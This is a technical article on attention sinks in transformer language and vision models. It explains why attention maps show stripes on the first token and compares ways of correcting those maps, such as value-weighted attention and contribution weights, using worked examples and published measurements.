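# How explicit or removed attention sinks change what attention patterns can tell us

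## Attention maps and what a sink does to them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. During attention, a token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens. A large model does this in hundreds or thousands of separate units called attention heads. Each head computes a table of weights that shows how much each token drew on every other. Researchers draw this table as a grid of shaded cells, called an attention map, and read it for evidence of what the model used when it processed the text.

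In most language models, the first token's column dominates that grid. This token is very often an artificial beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), which precedes every text and has no content of its own. An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from many tokens. Some newer models build the sink into the attention formula or make it unnecessary, and their maps look quite different from those of older models. Whether those maps also reveal more about the model depends on how a head works.

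### How one head works

Each token has a running vector, called its residual stream, and every layer of the model adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the attention heads in a layer as independent units that each read from the stream, do their own computation and add the result to the stream.

The computation starts with three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by them gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of token would be relevant to this one, and the key encodes what sort of token this one is. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, which yields a number that grows as the two vectors line up, and divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. In a model that writes from left to right,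 a token can attend to itself and to everything before it. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

Here i is the attending token, j is the attended token, and k runs over all the tokens that i can attend to. The head multiplies each attended token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A learned matrix, the output projection, then maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream.

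Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, while values and the output projection determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. An attention map shows only which tokens the head attends to. Each row of the map represents an attending token, each column represents an attended one, and darker cells mark larger weights. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a line just below the diagonal, and a sink produces a vertical stripe.

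### Why a row's weight has to go somewhere

Softmax divides every term by the total, so each row of the map sums to one. It also responds only to differences between scores. If four tokens all score 10, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the same happens if they all score minus 10. A head therefore can't lower its total attention when nothing in the text matches its query, and the weighted values still go into the residual stream.

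Suppose a head computes its output for "sat" in the sequence "BOS The cat sat". The value vectors below have two dimensions and have already passed through the output projection.

| Attended token | Weight | Value vector | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.90 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.09, 0) |
| The | 0.02 | (1, 0) | (0.02, 0) |
| cat | 0.06 | (1, 1) | (0.06, 0.06) |
| sat | 0.02 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.02) |
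| Output | 1.00 | | (−0.01, 0.08) |

Most of the head's output comes from "cat", which receives 6 percent of the attention, although anyone reading this row of the map would pick BOS. The output lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, where "cat" supplies 0.06 of the 0.08 and BOS supplies nothing. BOS does affect the first coordinate, where its −0.09 cancels the contributions of "The" and "cat". How much that cancellation counts as a contribution to the output depends on the measure used.

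The head keeps its update small by putting 90 percent of its weight on BOS, which has a short value vector. If it had spread its weight evenly over the four tokens, its output would have been (0.475, 0.5), more than eight times as long as its actual output. This near-zero update is called a no-op, and it requires the sink's value vector to be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on that vector's length in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. If the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value vector has length at most (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). This is because the other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so together they can cancel a vector of length at most εV. In the example, the bound is about 0.25, and the BOS value vector has length 0.1.

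For at least one kind of task, training cannot find a way to keep a head's output at zero without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a head that must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention weight on BOS at every position without a trigger. The proof is by contradiction. If a fair amount of weight fell on ordinary tokens where the output has to be zero, the value matrix would have to shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But the same matrix is used at the trigger, so the information needed to output their average there would be lost. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. As a control, Ran-Milo shows that attention with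 ReLU in place of softmax, whose rows need not sum to one, solves the same task with no weight on BOS.

The task is artificial, but heads in working models do similar things. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to BOS. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the one for BOS was the shortest and the one for the apostrophe the longest. Barbero and colleagues also give a reason why having many heads idle at once would help a deep model. Each round of attention mixes tokens together, and too many rounds blur them into one another. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a Gemma 7B prompt, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors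 without BOS than with it. This account is compatible with the sum-to-one argument, which explains how a head stays idle but not why so many do.

### How strong the sinks are

The usual measure of a sink is the sink score, the mean attention that a position receives over all the queries that can attend to it. For the first token of a text with T tokens, it is the average of the first column of the map. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row always contributes 1 and the score cannot fall below 1/T. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink when this score exceeds 0.3, a threshold they chose for convenience. By that count, 77 percent of the heads in GPT2-XL, 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 99 percent in LLaMA3-8B had a first-token sink on ordinary text.

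Sinks depend little on what the text is about. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens and still found sinks in 91 percent of heads. The first-token sink vanished only when they repeated a single token throughout, because every position then has the same internal vector. In the same model, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than the average for other tokens, as the no-op account requires. Its keys were also short, but it drew attention because they pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

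Other measurements are similar. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received 52 percent of all attention in GPT2-Medium. Barbero and colleagues report almost 80 percent for BOS on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. These averages don't show how a head's attention to the sink varies across tokens. A head with a sink score of 0.5 may give half its weight to BOS at every token, or it may be idle, with all its weight on BOS, for half the tokens and fully active for the rest.

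The score also doesn't measure what a sink contributes to the output, and researchers differ on whether a token must contribute little to count as a sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include low contribution in their definition, along with high attention, in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. Fesser and colleagues define a sink by attention alone, which is safer because tokens that receive high attention don't always contribute little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured both quantities in models that take images and text. In models where every layer could attend to the whole input, sinks among the image patches took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image and supplied 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. In Gemma-4, where some layers attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens, the image sinks had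 value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the output. Sinks of that kind can broadcast, adding the same sizeable vector to many tokens, but they leave the same stripe on the attention map as a sink that acts as a no-op.

### History of the observation

Researchers had seen this stripe before it was called an attention sink. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], a marker that separates and ends passages. [SEP] occurs twice in 128 tokens, so it would have received only about 1/64 of the attention if attention had been spread evenly.

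Clark and colleagues found evidence that heads attend to [SEP] as a "no-op" when their function does not apply. For example, one head that linked direct objects to their verbs mostly attended to [SEP] when processing words other than nouns. Using gradients, they also found that from layer 5 on, small changes in attention to [SEP] barely affected BERT's predictions. They considered whether [SEP] might instead gather information about the whole passage for other heads to use. In that case, heads should attend broadly when processing [SEP] itself, but they put over 90 percent of that attention on the [SEP] tokens. A year later, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the vectors that attention weights multiply and found that those for [SEP] were small, which helps explain why attention to it had so little effect.

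The current name came out of an engineering problem. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory in long conversations, but models run this way collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues traced the collapse to softmax, because the first tokens make up most of the denominator and deleting them inflates every other weight. They suggested that the first tokens take on this role because every later token can attend to them. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks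 Keep Language Models Stable*, the term comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that has only incoming edges.

### Clean maps and faithful maps

Deleting the BOS column and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one easily removes the stripe. In the example, this gives 0.2 for "The", 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "sat". The new row is easier to read, and it happens to rank the right token first. But the row would be the same if the value vector of BOS were (−5, 0), and the output would then be (−4.42, 0.08), nearly all of it from the deleted token.

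*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its result. A clean attention map is plausible, but its faithfulness has to be tested separately.

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of which inputs mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They trained models adversarially to reach similar predictions with different weights, but those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic, which suggests that the original ones had captured something.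 *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judges that the debate proved neither side right. The debate also has limited bearing on transformers, where hundreds of attention heads can interact, because it mostly concerned older recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) give more direct evidence on transformers in *Contribution Weights*. They ranked the tokens in four language models by several measures of importance, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. If a ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked tokens this way should harm predictions a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens should harm them very little. Raw attention weights performed worst of the measures they compared. The main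 experiments left the sink tokens untouched, so the stripe can't fully explain this result. Weight alone was a poor guide to influence even among ordinary tokens, and a design that only removes the sink may not fix that problem.

No single procedure settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Splitting the question into three narrower tests helps for designs that make the sink explicit or remove it.

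The most basic test is whether the map shows which tokens shape the output. In the running example, the map passes if "cat" has a high weight in its row because of what it contributes to the output, and if deleting the heavily weighted tokens changes the output more than deleting the others.

Sinks also make it harder to sort heads by function using attention maps, because heads with different jobs look alike when idle. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If there is none, they attend to the first token. On a text with few repetitions, such a head is hard to tell from the apostrophe head on a text without apostrophes. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2-7B, documented by Guo and colleagues, that shows varied patterns on computer code but concentrates on the first token on Wikipedia prose, so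 someone who looked only at the prose might classify it as useless.

The most demanding test is whether circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a given behaviour, become smaller or easier to follow. Better attention maps do not guarantee this. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues analysed depend on a head in an earlier layer, which passes each token's identity one position forward. The induction head's own map does not show that dependence, with or without a stripe down the first column.

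## Reading the map through value vectors

Researchers can correct an attention map for the sink's stripe without changing the model. The simplest correction deletes the sink's column, and more careful ones multiply each attention weight by some property of the token's value vector. These corrections need no retraining, so they are the baseline for judging redesigned models. If they already produce a faithful map from an ordinary model, building the sink into the architecture does little to help people interpret attention maps.

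### Deleting the sink column

Dropping BOS and rescaling the rest of the row gives, for every other token j,

renormalised(i, j) = weight(i, j) / (1 − weight(i, BOS))

The exponentials in the softmax stay the same and only the denominator loses a term, so this is exactly the row the head would have produced if BOS had been hidden from it and nothing else had changed.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applies this kind of correction to attention weights, which it uses to set how much each token of an answer counts in training. A manual inspection suggested that the first few tokens of each answer were mostly unimportant opening phrases, so the method gives them the average weight and rescales the others to keep the total at one.

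For someone studying a head, the trouble is that the division throws away how active the head is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes the lost factor explicit. If the value vector of BOS is close to zero, then

output(i) ≈ (1 − weight(i, BOS)) × Σⱼ renormalised(i, j) × value(j)

The factor in front is the implicit gate, one minus the sink mass (the share of the row that goes to the sink). In the running example it is 0.1. If BOS had taken 10 percent of the weight instead of 90, with the other tokens in the same proportions, the renormalised row would still be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the output would be (0.71, 0.72), more than twelve times as long as before. The renormalised map therefore doesn't show whether a head's output is close to zero or large.

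In real heads, this factor explains much of the variation in the length of the non-BOS output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone split each head's output in Llama 3.1 8B into the part from BOS and the part from all other tokens, and compared the length of the second part with the sink mass. A straight line that falls to zero when BOS takes all the attention fitted well, with a median R² above 0.7 in most layers. So the average that the renormalised weights describe keeps roughly the same length from token to token, and the gate scales it.

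It can also be hard to know which columns to delete, because a model may have several sinks, and a rule that removes every heavily attended token may remove the tokens that matter. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tried such a rule on questions about small objects in large images. It zeroed every image token that received more than 100 times an even share of attention, then checked how often the most-attended remaining token lay on the object the question asked about. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate rose from 0 to 20 percent, averaged over the upper half of the layers. Editing the sinks' keys so that they stopped attracting attention raised it to 45 percent. InternVL3-8B has almost no image sinks, and there the rule lowered the rate from 62 to 50 percent, because 85 percent of the tokens above the threshold were on the object.

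These differences affect software that acts on the map. When a program cropped the image to its most-attended region to give Qwen3-VL-8B a closer look, the crop missed the object 78 percent of the time with the raw map and 10 percent with the key-edited one. The key edit does change the model, but only in a separate pass that produces the map.

Rescaling can also mislead because it reassigns the sink's weight to content, when that weight would often have gone elsewhere. When *VisiPruner* (2025) removed the visual sink tokens from one example before the first layer, the sinks in the text gained 0.051 of the attention, close to the 0.053 that the removed tokens had held. Softmax divides freed weight in proportion to what the remaining tokens already have, and another sink usually has the most. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* forced the freed weight onto the other image tokens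 during inference. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention to the queried object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat.

There is still a case for leaving the sink out of a list of important tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the weighted value vectors of the most-attended tokens in a row of the attention map separate from those of the other tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the top 16 tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, the score was about 0.15 with BOS in the set and about 0.6 without it. The BOS vector is unlike the others, so including it makes the selected tokens look less coherent than they are. The score measures only geometry, so it doesn't show that the remaining tokens are the ones the model relies on.

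### Multiplying by the length of the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues kept the sink's column and changed the number in each cell. Value-weighted attention is

value-weighted(i, j) = weight(i, j) × ‖value(j)‖

where the value vector has already passed through the output projection and the bars stand for its length. The reasoning is that a head's output is a sum of weighted vectors, and a long vector moves the sum more than a short one.

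They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences. Within a typical head, the lengths of the value vectors varied by about 22 percent around their mean, enough to make weights and products differ. The rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69 for the separator token [SEP], −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The value vector of [SEP] therefore tends to be shorter when it receives more attention, which fits Clark and colleagues' reading of [SEP] as a no-op.

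Value vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector), while the attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT was reducing the contribution of uninformative words, which a raw attention map doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure against human word alignments. They trained a German-to-English translation system and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with raw weights and 25.0 percent with value-weighted attention. A dedicated alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 percent. Agreement with human alignments makes a map plausible, but it does not show whether the system used the aligned words to translate.

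In the running example, the products of attention weight and value vector length are 0.09 for BOS, 0.02 for "The", 0.085 for "cat" and 0.02 for "sat". Rescaled to sum to one, they become 0.42, 0.09, 0.39 and 0.09, so BOS still has the largest share. Its value vector is a tenth as long as that of "The", but its weight is 45 times as large.

In trained models too, a sink can have a short value vector without being negligible. In the five models that Mudarisov and colleagues examined, the median value vector of BOS was only 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as a typical one in the same head. Even so, in about 60 percent of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and about half of those in Gemma 7B, BOS was the token that most often had the largest product of attention weight and value vector length. (They measured lengths before the output projection and used the result to label heads.) *Attention Sinks in VLMs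 Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports something similar for the sink in the text part of the prompt. In seven models where every layer could attend to the whole input, the text sink's weighted value vector was on average 38 to 66 percent as long as the head's output at the layer where image sinks were strongest.

Value-weighted attention ignores direction, so two long vectors that point opposite ways both get high scores even though they cancel. In the example, BOS's score of 0.42 comes entirely from the first coordinate, where its contribution and those of "The" and "cat" almost completely cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B are, on average, nearly at right angles to the output, with a mean cosine of about 0.012. Much of the length that this measure counts therefore has little to do with the direction of the output.

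### Taking direction into account

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, scored tokens by how close their weighted vectors come to the output. Let d(i, j) be the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of token j's weighted vector and those of the output, and let ‖output(i)‖₁ be the sum of the absolute coordinates of the output itself. Then

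share(i, j) = max(0, ‖output(i)‖₁ − d(i, j)) / Σₖ max(0, ‖output(i)‖₁ − d(i, k))

A vector near the output gets a large share, and one too far away gets zero. The method measures distance with absolute differences because a few outsized coordinates dominate ordinary Euclidean lengths in these models. It applies the formula to the whole attention block, including all the heads, the residual stream and the normalisation step, rather than to single heads. Above the first layer, each position already holds a mixture of words, so the method multiplies the tables of successive layers to trace a result back to the input.

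They tested their measure by deleting words from the input and recording how much the probability of the model's original answer dropped. They compared a Euclidean distance version of the measure with vector length in BERT and two related models on four datasets, and distance did better every time. On short movie-review sentences, for instance, deleting the words ranked highest by distance lowered BERT's probability by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.13 for the words ranked highest by length.

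Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distance doesn't distinguish a vector that reinforces the output from one that opposes it, and that there is no principled way to turn distances into shares. On the second point, the formula above does produce shares that sum to one, but it does so by clipping and rescaling, and the shares are not parts of the output. Applied to the running example's head alone, without the residual stream, the formula gives "sat" a share of 1 and "cat" a share of 0. The vector for "cat" has 0.06 on the first coordinate, which BOS cancels in the output, and this mismatch lowers the share for "cat". With Euclidean distance, "cat" gets 0.28 and "sat" gets 0.72.

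Contribution weights, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose instead, measure how far each weighted vector reaches along the output:

contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) × ⟨value(j), output(i)⟩ / ‖output(i)‖²

The angle brackets stand for a dot product. The same quantity can be written as a product of three factors, with θ as the angle between the value vector and the output:

contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) × (‖value(j)‖ / ‖output(i)‖) × cos θ(i, j)

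Each token's contribution is the dot product of its weighted value vector with the output, divided by the output's squared length. The weighted value vectors add up to the output, so the contributions in a row add up to one. A negative contribution means that the token's weighted value vector has a component opposite to the output. For "cat" in the example, the dot product of (0.06, 0.06) with the output (−0.01, 0.08) is 0.0042 and the output's squared length is 0.0065, so the contribution is about 0.65.

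| Token | Attention | BOS deleted | Value-weighted, rescaled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.90 | – | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| cat | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| sat | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

"The" and "sat" have equal attention weights and equally long value vectors. They differ only in the last column, because the value vector for "sat" points in the direction of the output and the one for "The" doesn't.

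Contribution weights also omit information, because they ignore the part of a token's contribution that is perpendicular to the final output, including any part that cancels other tokens' contributions. BOS has a small positive score of 0.14, but setting its value vector to zero would change the output from (−0.01, 0.08) to (0.08, 0.08), a turn of about 52 degrees.

They also become erratic as the output shrinks, which happens in a no-op. If the value vector of BOS were (−0.1, −0.08) instead of (−0.1, 0), the output would fall to (−0.01, 0.008), the contribution of "cat" would drop from 0.65 to −0.73, and that of BOS would jump to 1.98. Cunningham and Muça Cirone have a second version that avoids most of this by comparing each weighted vector with the combined output of all the heads in the layer. An idle head then gets small entries, so this version keeps the information about activity that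 deleting the sink column loses. But a head's map now depends partly on the other heads' outputs.

### Tests that remove tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used the second version in the token-removal tests described earlier. They scored each token in each head by averaging a measure over all the positions that could attend to it, then removed tokens layer by layer, so each removal affected the layers above. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, mainly on maths word problems.

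Contribution weights, taken without their signs, did best at every removal rate in all four models. Value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output came next, followed by plain value-weighted attention and then raw attention. Dividing by the output's length helped only slightly, while adding direction helped most. The ranking was similar on educational web pages. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy for longer when contribution weights were used to choose which unimportant tokens to remove.

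The test somewhat favors value-based measures because it zeroes value vectors. Zeroing a very short vector can do little harm, even if the token has a high attention weight, and whatever its role. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting whole words, but they worked with much smaller models that read in both directions. The lead of contribution weights also narrowed when Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers together instead of within each layer, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became unstable.

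How the tests treat sinks matters more. The main tests never removed tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to BOS, on the grounds that such tokens have no meaning and would confuse a test of semantic importance. In an appendix, these tokens could also be removed. Removing the tokens with the highest attention then made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a smoother decline. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens.

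But the test counts a ranking as better if removing its top tokens does more damage, and by that criterion raw attention ranks tokens best once sinks are included. The models evidently need the sinks' short value vectors, perhaps because those vectors tend to point against the values of other tokens, and a measure that ranks sinks low does not reflect this. The same problem appeared at the other end of the ranking in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most of the measures rated them as marginal, and the model's predictions got worse early on when the supposedly unimportant tokens were removed. Contribution weights are the best-supported of these guides to ordinary tokens, but a low score is not good evidence that a sink is dispensable.

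### What is left of the first token

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also averaged each measure over all layers, heads and positions on web text to see how much of it went to the first token.

| First token's share by | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token gets 71 percent of the attention and supplies 14 percent of the output. The table's figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimal places, although the two models differ on other measurements in the paper, so one set is probably a copying error. The paper also states that contribution weights reduce the first token's share more than value-weighted attention does in every model, but in the 1B model the share is higher with contribution weights (0.243)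 than with value-weighted attention (0.147).

The fivefold gap in the 8B model comes partly from how the two figures are calculated, not just from the sink's value vector. The attention figure counts every head equally, but the contribution figure is relative to the layer's combined output, so heads with longer output vectors count for more. The heads with the most attention on the sink often have the shortest output vectors. Positive and negative contributions can also offset each other in the average.

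Entropy, which rises as a row's weight spreads over more tokens, is a better measure of what deleting the sink column reveals. In the 8B model, the entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. If the logarithm is natural, these values correspond to an even spread over roughly three and fourteen tokens. The raw map looks focused because of the sink, but the rows are fairly diffuse without it. Value-weighting hardly sharpens them (2.58 without the first token), but contribution weights lower the entropy to 2.27, or about ten tokens.

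A regression on the same model shows that direction matters more than length. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights, weight times length explained 58 percent, and weight times cosine explained 83 percent. For the first token, attention weight alone explained only 8 percent. An ordinary attention map is therefore a rough guide to what ordinary tokens contribute and almost no guide to what the sink contributes. Contribution weights are by definition the product of attention weight, length and cosine, so the regression can show which factors account for most of the variation, but not whether contribution weights are the right measure.

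### Costs and limits

These measures take little compute for a single text. Value-weighted attention needs only the length of each token's value vector in each head. Contribution weights need a dot product for every pair of tokens, but we can first map the output back through the head's output projection and compare it with the original short value vectors. The extra work is then about the same as computing the attention scores again. The bigger drawback is that a map of contribution weights is harder to read, because it has negative entries and no upper limit on the positive ones.

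All these measures cover only part of the model. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that attention weights and their transformed variants are unfaithful because the other components of a layer also affect how information mixes. Its alternative, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the whole layer's output changes, which requires recomputing the layer for each token. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their own method leaves out the classifier on top of the model, so it can't show which words favoured one answer over another.

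The biggest gap is that value vectors can't explain why a head attended where it did, because they aren't used to compute the attention weights. An entry in a value-weighted map can be small because the token didn't match the query, or because it matched very well but had a short value vector. Only the raw map distinguishes the two cases. For example, on a text without apostrophes, a map of contributions to the layer's output would show that the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B added little, but not that it responds to apostrophes.

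*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* shows how separate the two questions are. Short value vectors identified the image sinks in some model families but not in Gemma-4. The direction of the sinks' keys, which resembled that of the text sink's key, identified them in all seven models with strong image sinks. In four of those models, the researchers picked eight image tokens at random and gave them the text sink's key. Those eight tokens then received 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image, even though their value vectors were unchanged.

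## When attention to a sink is not a no-op

Ignoring the sink's column in an attention map is safe only if the sink adds little that matters to the head's output. The map alone can't show whether this is true, because several different computations produce the same stripe.

### No-op and broadcast

Fesser and colleagues contrast the no-op with the broadcast, in which a head adds the sink's sizeable value vector to every token that attends to it. If the head is performing a no-op, the sink's value vector should be close to zero, by the bound given earlier.

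The broadcast account makes a prediction about all the head's outputs together. If every token i gives the sink s a weight close to one, then

output(i) ≈ weight(i, s) × value(s)

and all the outputs are nearly multiples of one vector. Stacked as the rows of a matrix, they have a rank close to one. If the other tokens share at most ε of the weight, no row differs from this approximation by more than ε times the length of the longest value vector.

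When BOS has the value vector (−5, 0) in the running example, the output for "sat" is (−4.42, 0.08). A token that gave BOS 80 percent of its weight and split the rest in the same proportions would get (−3.84, 0.16), less than two degrees away in direction. With the original BOS vector of (−0.1, 0), the two outputs are (−0.01, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.16), about 34 degrees apart. Each token's attention weights are the same with either BOS vector.

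Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank of the output matrix U:

stable rank(U) = ‖U‖²_F / ‖U‖²₂

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the largest part of that sum that a single direction can account for. The stable rank is 1 when all the rows are multiples of one vector, and it grows as the rows spread over more directions. It describes the head's outputs, not the tokens they are added to. Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the differences between them.

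### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues designed a task for each of these two mechanisms to test whether training produces them. In the no-op task, a single head received sequences of 32 random vectors. It had to output zero for vectors on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the others, so a head that always output zero would fail. In every run, the head learned to use one token as a sink and shrank that token's value vector almost to zero. Sinks formed fastest when about half the vectors required a zero output, and they also formed when the head only had to shrink its output.

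The broadcast task used a network with two attention layers. In each sequence, the network had to find the token vector with the largest projection onto a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. After training, every position attended to that token. Its value vector was about as long as any other token's, and the broadcasting layer's output had a stable rank of about one.

Fesser and colleagues then altered the trained networks, and the table shows the mean squared error after each change. For the no-op task, they used a close variant in which idle tokens put 99 percent of their attention on the sink and active tokens put 1 percent on it.

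| Change | No-op task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.01 |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.14 | 0.59 | 2.27 |

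Removing the no-op sink's value vector did not hurt performance, but the head still needed somewhere to send its attention. When Fesser and colleagues deleted the sink's column inside the model, the idle tokens mixed in ordinary values instead, and the error rose more than sevenfold. A head can therefore depend on a column that contributes nothing to its output.

In the broadcast network, both layers sent more than 90 percent of their attention to the chosen vector, so their maps looked alike, but swapping in the sink's value from another sequence had different effects in each layer. In layer 2, the swap made the network broadcast the other sequence's vector, and the error measured against that vector fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The same swap in layer 1 lowered the error only to 1.87. The network depended on the layer 1 sink, but that sink's value did not carry the content that reached the output.

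### Sinks in pretrained vision transformers

A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens and usually adds a [CLS] token to represent the whole image. Fesser and colleagues found that in several of these models, [CLS] was the main sink in early layers and patches were the main sinks in later ones. Sinks were also specific to certain heads. In DINOv2-Large, some heads had a sink for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

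The sinks in DINOv2-Giant fell into two groups when compared by the length of their value vectors, relative to those of other tokens, and the stable rank of the head's output. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, as a no-op requires. In deeper layers, the sinks' value vectors were of ordinary length and the head's output had a stable rank near one, as in a broadcast. The split was similar in OpenAI's CLIP Large and in a version of DINOv2-Giant whose sinks had moved to registers, which are extra learned tokens in the input.

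This diagnostic depends mainly on the length ratio, because stable rank ignores scale. A head whose outputs are all tiny multiples of one vector would also have a stable rank near one. When Fesser and colleagues later counted sinks in models they had trained themselves, they used the ratio alone, classifying a sink as a no-op at 0.2 or below and as a broadcast at 0.5 or above. About a quarter of the sinks in their baseline model fell between these thresholds and so fit neither category.

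They also tested whether the diagnostic predicts what a sink does, by changing sinks in pretrained models and measuring how much the patches' final vectors moved. For sinks with short value vectors, it made little difference whether they set the value to zero, replaced it with the head's average sink value or took it from another image. Inserting an ordinary token's value or removing attention to the sink moved the final vectors much more. The no-op task gave the same results.

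For the broadcast-like sinks, setting the value to zero changed the final vectors substantially, which confirms that the model uses what these sinks add. But replacing the value with the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. These heads therefore broadcast largely the same content for every image, unlike in the toy task, where the content came from the sequence itself. They worked more like a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input.

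Su and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where the vectors that sinks add are nearly identical across tokens and texts. In a left-to-right model, the value vector of BOS has to be constant because BOS is always the same token in the same position and can attend only to itself. The text can change only how much of that vector each later token receives.

### Short value vectors in language models

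*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) explains how models give BOS its short value vector. The sink's residual stream contains a vector that hardly varies with the input. The key matrix separates this vector from those of ordinary tokens, the query matrix turns every token's query towards it, and the value matrix maps it almost to zero, so the weights themselves make attention to the sink a no-op.

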